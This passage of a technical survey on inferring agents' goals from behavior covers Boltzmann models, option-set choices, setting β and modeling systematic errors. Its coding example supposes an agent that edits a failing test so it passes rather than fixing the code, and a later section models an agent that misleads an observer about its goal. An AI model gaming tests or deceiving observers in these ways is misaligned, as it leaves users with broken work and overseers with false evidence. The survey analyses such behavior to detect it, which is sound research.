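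The benefit for inferring goals is less clear. Bobu and colleagues simulated demonstrations from each model and inferred the reward with both, and each model did better on the data it had generated. They then had 12 people guide a robot arm in three household tasks. There were too many possible trajectories to enumerate, so they drew samples of 10 to 1,000 and checked how much the inferred reward varied from sample to sample. In the task of keeping a coffee mug away from a laptop, LESS gave steadier results from a single demonstration with samples of up to 100, but not with larger ones. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was steadier. They attribute this to the rule learning most from demonstrations in sparse regions, where few alternatives are close to the observed trajectory. A few such demonstrations can dominate the result, so the inferred reward can be consistent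 across samples and still be wrong.

A network also may not ignore duplicates as people mostly do. A network trained with an entropy bonus favors a direction with many buttons, just as it favors a room with many doors. If it is otherwise indifferent and has three buttons for right and one for left, it moves right three quarters of the time. The correct option set for such a network is therefore the full list of buttons, with duplicates kept separate.

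### When the list contains options the agent never had

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper is the only one they notice. An observer who assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrappers and high prices. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) use this example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* to introduce a study of what happens when the assumed set of options differs from the real one.

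Freedman and colleagues built four 20 × 20 grids containing lava and a goal square. A simulated person, who knew how bad the lava was and the reward or penalty for each extra step, picked the best demonstration from their own option set. A simulated robot updated its beliefs about those two quantities using a different set, then acted on the average of its beliefs. *Regret* is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had used the person's real set, so it is negative when the mistake helps. The experiment left out cases where the person does something the robot thought impossible, since those reveal the mistake at once. It covered 24 random cases for each of the five remaining kinds of error. The "best option" in the table is the best one across both sets.

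| Assumed set compared with the real one | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some options missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Some options missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in all five rows, so most of the errors did not change what the robot did. The large average in the last row comes from a few very large regrets, the worst of which was 24.7. In the first two rows the effects are exactly equal and opposite. Too small a set makes the robot overconfident and too large a set makes it underconfident, because the set determines how many alternatives the robot thinks the person rejected. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would choose the same thing from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets reverses the sign of the regret.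 The errors therefore cancel on average if both arrangements are equally likely, but this does not help an investigator who has assumed one particular wrong set.

The disastrous errors happen when the person's choice is the worst option on the assumed list. In one example, the person has only two poor routes and takes the one that crosses slightly less lava. The robot's list omits the other poor route and adds several shorter routes with less lava. The robot concludes that the person enjoys lava and long journeys, when in fact the person dislikes both.

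Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of a large assumed set, which is less likely to omit the options the person turned down. But extra options can also cause errors. In their fifth grid, for example, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, as a real person might on hearing the word "goal". The robot's assumed set also included a route that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. Including that one route led to a regret of 0.67, compared with an average of 0.23 for errors of that type. Freedman and colleagues also note that drawing option sets at random is unrealistic.

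The agent that never learned to walk left is a similar case, since its only real option in test A is to step right. If the investigator lists both directions, ten repetitions give false odds of 22,000 to 1 for the rightward goal. Freedman and colleagues argue that adding extra options to the list can't by itself make the agent's choice the worst one on it, but their argument requires the agent to have at least two real options, so it doesn't apply here. A level in which both goals require walking left would show whether a step left belongs on the list.

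### Tokens, tool calls, answers and plans

A language-model agent works on a task by writing text and calling tools such as a file editor. An investigator can treat its options as single tokens, tool calls, finished answers or whole plans, and this decision can affect the prediction more than the choice of rule for how the agent picks among them.

Suppose a coding agent faces a failing test and can either repair the code or edit the test so that it passes. Under a *correct-code goal*, a repair is worth 2 and editing the test is worth 0. Under a *passing-tests goal*, both are worth 2. Let β = 1 with no discounting. The investigator might list two plans, repair or edit. They might instead list six finished answers, consisting of five different patches that repair the code and one edited test. Or they might list tool calls. If the agent makes ten calls on the way to a repair and could edit the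 test at any of them, it faces the same choice with the same value gap ten times.

| Options | Edits the test, correct-code goal | Edits the test, passing-tests goal | An edit favors passing-tests by | A repair favors correct-code by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans | 12% | 50% | 4.2 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Six answers | 2.6% | 17% | 6.3 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Ten tool calls | 72% | 99.9% | 1.4 to 1 | 290 to 1 |

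If the options are tool calls, the model predicts that an agent that wants correct code will tamper with the test in most runs, so tampering is weak evidence about its goal. If the options are plans, tampering is stronger evidence and a repair is weak evidence. An investigator could check which model is closer by lengthening the task without changing the temptation to tamper. If the task takes twenty calls, the tool-call model predicts that an agent with the correct-code goal will edit the test 92% of the time, while the plan model still predicts 12%.

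There are two ways to stop the five near-identical patches from counting five times. Jeon and colleagues describe an agent that first chooses a kind of response, then a response of that kind. If the agent chooses the kind by its expected reward, five equally good patches count no more than one, and the probability of an edit returns to 12%. The prior-weighted rule also works when it fits how the agent was trained. Under that rule, the probability of a group of equally rewarded answers is proportional to their total probability under the starting model, however many ways there are to word them.

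Near-copies can also distort the reward that a developer trains on. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study how developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons of answers. If everyone shared one reward function and followed the Boltzmann rule, enough comparisons would recover it whatever answers were in the data. When people disagree, the fitted reward ranks answers by how often they win against the others in the data, so adding near-copies changes the ranking. In a test using descriptions of Paris and simulated judges who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance, adding near-copies changed the top-rated theme from romance to art. Weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it largely removed the effect. Procaccia and colleagues make no claim about how often near-copies distort rewards in practice.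 *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that developers can merge exact copies before training, but that near-copies are harder to deal with.

The agent in the coding example could also ask the user whether the code or the test is wrong, or decline to continue. Suppose asking has a value of 2 under the correct-code goal, because the answer leads to a proper repair, and 0 under the passing-tests goal. The probability of a repair is now 47% under both goals, so observing a repair doesn't favor either one. With only two plans on the list, a repair favored the correct-code goal by 1.8 to 1. The result changes because the agent's choice not to ask is now counted as evidence, and it favors the passing-tests goal by the same 1.8 to 1. If a tester deletes the runs in which the agent asked or refused and analyzes the rest with two options, the analysis is valid under the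 Boltzmann rule but loses that evidence.

Jeon and colleagues simulated a grid with lava, where a person could either correct a robot's path or switch it off. The robot learned more about the reward when it took account of the option the person had not used. When the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random, however, drawing conclusions from that choice led to high regret. The same risk applies to an agent trained never to ask questions. Its silence reflects the training, but a tester who reads it as a choice will count it as evidence against the correct-code goal in every run.

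### Agents that choose with an observer in mind

So far the agent has cared only about what its actions achieve, but an agent that knows someone is drawing conclusions from its behavior may also care what they conclude. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a *literal* person, who simply pursues the goal, from a *pedagogic* one, who chooses behavior that will teach the goal to an observer.

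In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and watches a person to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route. If it is forbidden, they keep to the pavement. A robot that initially thinks grass is as likely to be allowed as forbidden, and then sees the person on the pavement, should lower its probability that grass is allowed to one third. A pedagogic person would always walk on the grass if it were allowed, to show the robot that it is. A robot that expects to be taught therefore concludes from the same walk that grass is forbidden. That certainty is unfounded if the person was not trying to teach.

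Milli and Dragan prove that when a person and a robot share a payoff, taking a teacher literally is never worse than mistaking plain behavior for teaching. A literal robot by definition responds best to a literal person, who behaves plainly, so expecting teaching from that person cannot raise the payoff. A pedagogic person, who acts to teach, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does.

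They checked this on data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids of colored tiles, some after being told that a learner would study their moves. The robot that expected teaching did worse than the literal robot with people who were not teaching, as the proof implies. It also did slightly worse with people who were teaching, though that difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people told to teach.

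Giving the robot a model that predicted the teachers' behavior better did not help. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show how better prediction can fail to improve inference. Two goals can each lead to two of three behaviors, and only one behavior is possible under both. Seeing either of the others identifies the goal under any model that correctly specifies which behaviors are possible under each goal, however badly it estimates their frequency. A model can therefore predict those two behaviors much more accurately while still misestimating how likely the shared behavior is under each goal, and those are the only probabilities that affect the inference.

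Their pedagogic model adds a bonus to the person's reward, equal to κ times the increase in a literal observer's belief in the true goal. In test A, with β = 1 and an observer who starts at even odds, the revealing step raises that belief from 0.50 to 0.73 and the other step lowers it to 0.27. With κ = 2, the gap between the two steps grows from 1 to 1.9, so a step right favors the rightward goal by 6.8 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1.

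Milli and Dragan consider only positive values of κ. A negative value describes an agent that gains by misleading the observer. At κ = −2 the gap nearly disappears, and the step is worth 1.1 to 1 as evidence. At κ = −4 an agent with the rightward goal steps left 70% of the time, and an investigator who uses the plain Boltzmann rule will on average become more confident in the coin goal. The proof that literal interpretation is safer assumes that the agent and the observer both want the observer to get the answer right, so it does not apply to this agent.

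## Setting the strength of the noise

Most of the odds worked out so far assume β = 1. With a value gap of 1, a step right in test A is worth 2.7 to 1 as evidence at β = 1, 148 to 1 at β = 5, and only 1.1 to 1 at β = 0.1. The investigator can't choose among these values by watching the agent, so needs another reason to prefer one.

### Why β and the scale of the reward go together

The Boltzmann rule uses β and the value gap only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β changes no prediction. The same trade-off appears in the soft Bellman equations, where 1/β is the weight on entropy, and in the prior-weighted rule, which divides the reward by λ. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes it in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves exactly like an erratic player with a lot at stake. *Partial Identifiability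 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if the investigator knows β, Boltzmann behavior determines the reward, including its scale, except for adjustments that never affect a choice.

This does little harm when an investigator wants to recover one reward function, since doubling the rewards doesn't change which behavior is best. It matters much more when the investigator is comparing goals. Suppose the investigator leaves the prize for the rightward goal at 10 but writes the coin goal with a prize of 100 instead of 10, which doesn't change either goal in substance. In test A, the gap under the coin goal grows from 1 to 10. At β = 1, the probability that an agent with the coin goal steps right falls from 0.27 to 0.00005, and a single step right favors the rightward goal by 16,000 to 1.

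The choice of units can also produce evidence for one goal over the other when both favor the same action. Suppose both goals favor a step right, with a gap of 10 under the coin goal and 1 under the rightward goal. If the agent steps right 20 times out of 20, the evidence favors the coin goal by 530 to 1, because the model predicts near-perfect behavior under the coin goal and frequent slips under the rightward goal. If the agent steps left once in the 20, the evidence favors the rightward goal by 15 to 1. With β fixed, the size of a goal's rewards determines how reliably the model expects the agent to pursue it, so an investigator who picks the units casually makes an assumption about reliability without meaning to.

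### Ways to fix the value

The simplest way to set β is by convention. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that earlier work often leaves β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or uses one heuristic value for every kind of evidence. A conventional β makes results easy to reproduce, but it provides no information about the agent until the units of reward have been fixed separately.

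Normalizing the rewards fixes the units. Jeon and colleagues restrict their candidate reward functions to vectors of length 1, on the grounds that scale makes no difference. That is true in the experiments where they do so, which treat people as optimal, but not under a Boltzmann rule with a fixed β. The length then has to be set somehow, and *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), which models noisy comparisons and ratings, says that one parameter "can (and must) be fixed". Virk and colleagues show that assuming the wrong length leads to the wrong temperature. If the true length is 5 and the true temperature is 2, assuming a length of 1 gives an estimated temperature of 0.4. The relative weights of the features are still estimated correctly.

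Normalizing is more of a concern when comparing rival goals, because it also determines how strongly an agent with one goal is assumed to care compared with an agent with the other. Suppose the investigator scales each goal so that its average gap over tests A and B is 1. The coin goal's gaps shrink from 1 and 4 to 0.4 and 1.6, while the rightward goal's gap in test A grows from 1 to 2. A step left in test A now favors the coin goal by 5 to 1, up from 2.7 to 1, only because the scaling included test B.

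An investigator can set the scale using an agent's response to something of known value. In the procedure from *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), the investigator first estimates the product of β and a person's costs from their choices, then offers choices with different payments. The person's response to the payments gives β, and dividing the product by β gives the costs. An investigator has no obvious equivalent of money for a network whose goal is unknown.

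The remaining option is to measure β on *known-goal tasks*, where instruction or construction fixes what the agent is after. Ghosal and colleagues choose the β that gives the observed choices the highest likelihood. As in Jeon and colleagues' derivation, that is the β at which the model's average reward equals the agent's. With two options a gap g apart and a slip rate s, the answer is

β = log((1 − s)/s) / g

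A slip rate of 10% with a gap of 1 again gives β = 2.2. If that rate comes from two slips in 20 trials, three slips would have given 1.7 and one slip 2.9. No slips would have made β infinite, and the model would then assign zero likelihood to any mistake, as the optimal-agent model does. The estimate also depends on the units of the known goal. To use it for the coin goal, the investigator has to assume that the agent cares about the coin as much as it did about the instructed prize, and that it makes mistakes at the same rate in both tasks.

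An investigator who can't justify one value can spread belief over many and average:

P(behavior | R) = ∫ P(behavior | R, β) p(β) dβ

Here p(β) is the investigator's prior over values of β. Averaging over β takes more computation than using a single value. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which puts a prior on the quality of each user's judgments, finds that the averages generally have no exact formula and need numerical integration or random sampling. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) reduces the computation for a similar parameter, the reliability of each human annotator, by starting from a prior with a mean of 0.83 and estimating the single best value along with the scores. It cautions that the result is the model's estimate, not an independent measure of accuracy.

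Averaging over β also reduces the effect of arbitrary reward units, provided the prior is wide and uniform on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying a goal's rewards by 10 then has the same effect as shifting the prior by a factor of 10, and the shifted prior still covers most of the original range. Another way to reduce the effect of units is to use the β that fits each goal best, as MacDermott and colleagues do when they fit a level of competence. The table shows the odds in favor of the rightward goal after one step right in test A.

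| Treatment of β | Both goals have a gap of 1 | Coin goal rewritten with a gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 16,000 to 1 |
| Averaged over 0.01 to 100, log scale | 3.1 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 |
| Best β for each goal | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The last row doesn't depend on the choice of units, but it weakens the evidence against the coin goal. That goal's best β is 0, which describes an agent that wants the coin but walks at random. Every goal makes the same predictions at β = 0, so no goal can fit worse than random behavior would. Ten steps to the right therefore count against the coin goal by only about 1,000 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 at β = 1.

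### What a wrong β costs

Ghosal and colleagues measured how much these choices matter when a robot infers what a person wants. Their simulated people faced a 10 × 10 grid with tiles of four colors, and a reward function gave each color a value. The robot saw five demonstrations, five comparisons between two trajectories, or five emergency stops, in which the person picks the moment to halt the robot. In the *default* condition, the robot assumed β = 1. In the *fitted* condition, it first estimated β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions. In the *oracle* condition, it knew the true β. Regret here is the reward the robot lost by acting on its average belief, as a share of the gain that perfect knowledge would have brought over random behavior.

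The fitted robot did about as well as the oracle. The default robot did much worse when people were very noisy, where β = 1 overestimated how rational they were. When people were more rational than the default assumed, its regret was close to that of the other robots, but its estimates of the color values were less accurate.

In Test A, overestimating β can make an investigator confident in the wrong goal. Suppose the agent has the coin goal and a true β of 1. In 12% of runs, it goes the wrong way on at least three of five steps. In those runs, an investigator who assumes β = 5 will favor the wrong goal by at least 148 to 1, while one who assumes β = 0.5 may favor it by only 1.6 to 1 and will probably recover after a few more steps. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They conclude that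 an investigator without a good estimate of β should err on the low side.

That advice has an exception. They argue that a low β is safe with an optimal person because the true reward then has the highest likelihood whatever β the robot assumes. Their proof compares only the numerators of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim fails in general once the denominators are included. Suppose an optimal agent gains 0.1 each time it goes right, but would gain 1 under a rival hypothesis. At β = 1, each step right has a probability of 0.52 under the true goal and 0.73 under the rival, so 20 correct steps favor the rival by about 750 to 1. At β = 100, the two are practically tied. Setting β too low therefore biases the inference against any goal for which the choices in the test matter little.

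The value of β also affects which kind of evidence is most informative. Jeon and colleagues had found that demonstrations are best early on, while comparisons are better for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues used the same β for every kind of feedback and found that demonstrations were the most informative at high β and comparisons at low β. A person giving a demonstration can do anything, and a noisy person with many options will often do something that reveals nothing. Suppose an agent can go for the coin, go for the end of the level, or do any of eight other things. The prize it wants is worth 2, the other prize is worth 0, and each of the eight other things is worth 1 under both goals. At β = 1 it picks one of the eight uninformative options 72% of the time. If the investigator removes them, every choice is informative. Free behavior has an advantage when the investigator doesn't know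 which two options to offer, because a fairly rational agent will then show what it cares about on its own.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested their method on seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The demonstrations were deliberately hard because the marker kept sliding unless the person steered it six times a second. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and used it to infer the fifth. Fitting helped with demonstrations (p = 0.02) and helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they are not fully independent. Participants could see the reward function on the screen, but Ghosal and colleagues concede that in many settings researchers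 can't give a person a known reward function. The same difficulty arises with a network that may not adopt the goal it is given.

### Bias that passes for noise

A wrong β does limited harm if the rest of the model is correct. With plenty of data and a reward that can take any scale, it only rescales the inferred reward, which is why Skalse and Abate can prove that the Boltzmann rule is robust to this mistake. The harm in the grid experiments comes from having few observations and a fixed reward scale. By contrast, no value of β reproduces a *systematic error* by the agent, yet fitting β will still return an estimate.

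Calibrating β on known-goal tasks can make the mistake worse for the agent that never learned to walk left. If the tasks have a gap of 1 and a quarter of them require a step left, the agent fails that quarter and succeeds at the rest. Its 75% success rate gives a fitted β of log 3, or 1.1, which looks like an ordinary, moderately noisy agent. In test A, ten steps right then give false odds of 59,000 to 1 for the rightward goal, which is worse than at β = 1. Fitting β separately for left and right tasks would expose the problem, since the estimate would be infinitely high for right tasks and infinitely low for left tasks.

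Ghosal and colleagues ran a broader version of this test with simulated biases. Myopic people discounted the future too heavily, people with an extremal bias attended mainly to the most intense moment of an experience, and optimistic or pessimistic people misjudged the odds of good outcomes. The robot had no model of these biases except in the oracle condition, where its model was exact. Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and for the extremal bias. When both were present, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for the oracle. Fitting did not help with optimism, and for the other biases a large gap to the oracle often remained.

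A low fitted β helps in such cases because it makes the robot cautious about misleading evidence, but only a model of the error itself can correct for the error's direction. Ghosal and colleagues looked for warning signs and found two partial ones. For optimism, the fitted β varied more from one reward function to the next, so a value calibrated on known goals did not carry over to unknown ones. In some settings, the Boltzmann policy fitted the biased behavior badly under every reward function. With extreme myopia, however, the fit was good and β was stable, but the robot still failed because all the candidate rewards explained the behavior about equally well. A good fit and a stable β therefore don't show that the errors are noise.

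### Letting β change from one choice to the next

Using a single β means assuming that an agent is equally careful about everything. Jeon and colleagues allow a separate β for each piece of feedback. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) goes further and gives each comparison a separate β for each feature of the task. For example, a robot that is unsure how far to stay from people can show someone two trajectories and ask them to attend to that distance. Before the person answers, the robot sets β to zero for all other features, which assumes that the person ignores them. If the person's answer is also influenced by one trajectory passing close to a laptop, the robot will wrongly attribute that influence to the distance from people.

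Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β after seeing the answer. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that Zeng and colleagues set out, and change how the reward model learns from people's choices between answers. A second language model, acting as judge, estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first number mentioned. The weight on that comparison is

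β = logistic(k × (θ − D)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The threshold θ is the estimate at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β changes around it. On the larger of the two datasets, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. These values make the formula close to a step function, with β = 0.998 for a comparison with D = 0.2 and β = 0.002 for one with D = 0.6.

Horter and colleagues used tests of cognitive bias to build pairs of answers, one correct and one biased, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on these preferences and counted how often it gave the correct answer.

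| Model | Correct answers, larger dataset |
|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 42.4% |
| Trained with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0, or random | about 1.7% |
| Trained with β set by the judge | 67.6% |

Every fixed β fails because β trades off against the scale of the reward. If three annotators in four prefer the biased answer, the best-fitting reward puts that answer ahead by (log 3)/β. Changing β changes only the size of this lead, so reinforcement learning still pushes the model toward the biased answer. With the judge's weights of 0.998 and 0.002, the best fit instead puts the correct answer ahead by 5.6.

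The correction comes from the judge, and the results closely follow the judge's accuracy. For the 21 kinds of bias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with the fixed-β model. For the four kinds where it was less than 55% accurate, the share rose by at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labeled examples of each kind of bias to reverse the judge's scores where it was consistently wrong. On the smaller dataset, they tried a β that depended only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, not on which answer the annotator chose. The model then answered 9.4% of questions correctly, no better than the 9.9% with β = 1.

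For training a reward model, this is a sensible way to discount suspect data, although the annotators were simulated and real ones may err in ways the judge shares. As a behavioral model for testing goals, it has two defects. First, its probabilities don't sum to one. With the correct answer ahead by 5.6, the formula gives the correct choice a probability of 0.996 and the biased choice 0.497, so it can weight choices that have already happened but can't predict the next one. Second, it can make the inference circular. If a judge who believes in the coin goal marks every step to the right in test A as a habit and sets its β near zero, only steps to the left will count, and the inference will favor the coin goal whatever the agent does. An investigator can avoid this by fixing β from the situation before seeing the choice, as Merker and colleagues do, but the test with β set by the question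 alone suggests that this may recover much less.

### Sampling temperature is a different setting

The terms are easy to confuse because β is an inverse temperature and language models have a temperature of their own. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls β itself "temperature". Horter and colleagues' main experiment has three separate settings. The rationality β lies between 0 and 1 and describes the annotators. A setting named "beta", equal to 0.04, sets the penalty for departing from the starting model and corresponds to λ in the prior-weighted rule. The sampling temperature, equal to 0.7, controls how randomly the model draws its tokens.

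Lowering the sampling temperature makes an agent follow its network's scores more closely, including where they reflect habits from earlier training, gaps in knowledge or mistaken estimates of value. If the scores exactly tracked the values of actions under the supposed goal, as Buchanan and Foster assume, lowering the temperature would raise β, and at zero the agent would be optimal.

At a sampling temperature of 1, the agent with the coin goal and a strong habit of stepping right took the wrong step in test A 97% of the time. At a temperature of 2 this falls to 86%, and at zero it rises to 100%, so turning off the randomness makes this agent worse at pursuing its goal. A temperature of zero can also fail for a model without such a habit, because the model then picks the most likely next token at each step, and the most likely opening doesn't always lead to the best complete answer.

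At temperature zero a model's choices are fixed, so repeating a prompt adds no information. To estimate β, an investigator instead has to vary the wording, the layout and the size of the gap in value between the options, and count how often the model's choices go against its known goal.

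## Modeling systematic errors

Under the Boltzmann rule, each repetition of a mistake counts as new evidence about the agent's goal. In test A with β = 1, the rule gives an agent with the coin goal a 27% chance of stepping right on the first run, and still 27% on the eleventh if it stepped right on all of the first ten. Ten such steps give odds of 22,000 to 1 against the coin goal. These odds are correct only if the slips are independent. If the agent steps right out of habit, the odds should hardly change after the first step.

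Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate the problem with a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. An observer who knows the person's goal and uses the Boltzmann rule still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day. The rule amounts to a single policy with fixed action probabilities in each state, so observing past actions can't improve its predictions.

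### Drawing one policy and keeping it

Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy is to apply the exponential to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected return of policy π. The agent draws one policy at the start and keeps it, so each observed action is evidence about which policy it drew and helps predict its later actions. The formula also needs a *base distribution*, which sets how common each kind of policy is before rewards are considered. Laidlaw and Dragan use a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities, with parameter α = 0.2. A small α favors policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state.

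In test A, a policy is one number, the probability of stepping right. When α = 0.2, β = 1 and the gap is 1, the two models compare as follows.

| Steps right so far | Odds for the rightward goal, Boltzmann | Odds, policy drawn once | Chance that a coin-seeker steps right next, Boltzmann | Same chance, policy drawn once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 27% | 79% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 27% | 95% |
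| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 27% | 98% |

However long the run continues, the odds in the third column never pass 2.7 to 1, because the agent made only one choice.

These numbers assume that J scores a single run of the test. If J adds up the rewards of all ten runs, a bad habit lowers J by ten times as much, the model gives that habit a much lower probability, and ten steps right favor the rightward goal by 13,000 to 1. Drawing the policy once therefore protects the inference only if J doesn't count every repetition in full. In a long game, J does count repetitions, and the discount factor determines how many.

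There are too many real policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network. Their method needs a simulator of the environment, the reward function, β and α. The network takes the current state and a vector of random numbers, and returns action probabilities, so each vector corresponds to one policy. Training pushes the network toward policies with high returns, while a second network keeps the policies varied by penalizing the first when they become too easy to tell apart from the base distribution. To predict behavior, Laidlaw and Dragan sampled 50,000 policies, played one game with each, and trained a third network to predict the next action from everything the player had done so far.

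"The Boltzmann Policy Distribution" (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) tests both models on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The recordings cover three kitchen layouts, and each game lasted about three minutes. The Boltzmann rule predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing in any layout. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other people playing the same layouts, although it had seen no human data before the game began.

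Much of the Boltzmann rule's error came from failing to predict that the players would stand still most of the time. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed those moments, the rule's predictions improved but were still worse than those of the other two models. A version with no information about the reward seemed to rival the full model until they removed the same moments, and then it predicted poorly. So knowing the goal did help, but a comparison that includes every action exaggerates how badly the Boltzmann rule describes deliberate choices.

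They also trained cooking partners on each model and paired them with a simulated human. Partners trained on the policy distribution did better in all three layouts than those trained on the Boltzmann rule. Giving them a memory of the human's earlier actions made little difference, so the benefit may have come more from training with varied partners than from learning an individual's habits.

Laidlaw and Dragan expect better predictions to improve reward inference, but they did not test this. An investigator comparing goals would have to repeat the training for each goal hypothesis, and in Overcooked the training took 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. The model suits a trained network in one respect, since training also produces a single policy that then stays fixed. But training may not select policies in proportion to exp(βJ). Training fresh agents, as Langosco and colleagues considered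 doing, would test this directly.

### Agents that stop thinking early

The policy distribution represents persistent errors but not why the agent makes them. Another approach is to model the cause, which is often that finding the best action takes too much computation. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes to the orange star when the route there is easy to find, and settles for the blue star when that route is equally long but harder to find. The Boltzmann rule predicts the same behavior in both mazes because it depends only on each action's true value.

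Their model supposes that the agent runs some planning procedure for a limited number of steps, its *budget* b, and then acts on the best answer so far. The budget varies from one decision to the next, and the investigator adds up the possibilities:

P(a | s, R) = Σ_b p(b) × P(a | s, R, b)

Given observed behavior and a guess at the planning procedure, fitting the model yields an estimate of the reward function and a distribution p(b) over budgets for each agent or group of agents. Running the procedure separately for every budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues restrict the model to *anytime algorithms*, which can be stopped at any point and still give a usable answer. A single run to the largest budget then also gives the answers for all the smaller ones.

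They tried the model on three tasks:

| Task | What the model predicts | Budget model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with five exits, simulated agents | Next move | 44% | 20% |
| Describing one of three colors, grouped by players' skill | Color the speaker meant | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| The same, grouped by difficulty | Color the speaker meant | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, grouped by players' strength | Next move | 44.17% | 43.77% |

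The competing model is a Boltzmann model except in chess, where it is a search model that varies how far players rely on their first impression of a position. The large gain comes from the maze, where Jacob and colleagues generated the behavior from their own model, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The competing model's 20% there is also below the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. The fitted model recovered the budgets almost perfectly, so Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to the rewards it inferred, which matter most to someone who wants to know the agent's goal.

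On human data the gains are small or absent. In chess, the advantage is about 48 of the 12,040 test moves. The chess experiment also didn't test how well the model infers goals, since every player was trying to win and the researchers had fitted the value of positions beforehand. Still, the budgets rose with the player's strength, the opponent's strength and the time allowed, which suggests that they measure something like how far ahead people think.

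### Plans that run out partway

An agent with a small planning budget may also commit itself to a plan that can't succeed. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) describes a maze with locked doors, keys that work once, and three gems. One agent wants the blue gem and uses its only key on a door that brings it closer, without seeing that it needed to collect two more keys first, so it can no longer reach the gem. An observer who assumes the agent plans well would doubt that it wanted the blue gem.

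In one model, the agent searches for a route until it has explored a randomly drawn number of positions. It then follows the partial plan to the most promising position it found, and searches again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens. The search is noisy but the agent carries out its plan faithfully, so its mistakes last as long as the plan does.

The inference method, *Sequential Inverse Plan Search*, starts with a list of possible goals and creates several imaginary agents for each, typically ten, each of which makes its own partial plan. As the real agent moves, the method gives more weight to the imaginary agents whose plans match its actions, and it extends a plan only when the real agent has gone beyond it. It can also discard poor matches and replace them with new guesses. After every step, it outputs a probability for each goal.

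Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with a Boltzmann method that first computes the value of every action under every goal. That computation often took too long to finish, so they added an *oracle* version that was given in advance the positions the agent would visit and concentrated on those. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first when the agent was three quarters of the way through its journey. The average computing time per step is in brackets.

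| Task | Inverse plan search | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 67% (2.6 s) | 92% (0.2 s) | 86% (0.1 s) |
| Doors, keys and gems, 3 goals | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 80% (7 s) |
| Spelling words with blocks, 5 goals | 91% (4.2 s) | 56% (64 s) | 96% (2.1 s) |
| Attacks on computer servers, 20 goals | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6 s) |

The Boltzmann method usually picked the right goal when it had good values. Most of its failures here came from computing those values, and the planning model's main advantage was that it avoided that computation. The planning model also gave the true goal a higher probability in the last three tasks, such as 0.87 in the server task, compared with 0.53 for the oracle. The planning model generated some of the test behavior itself, which favors it, but when five people supplied the behavior, it still ranked the true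 goal first in 79% of cases in the gem maze and 73% in the block task.

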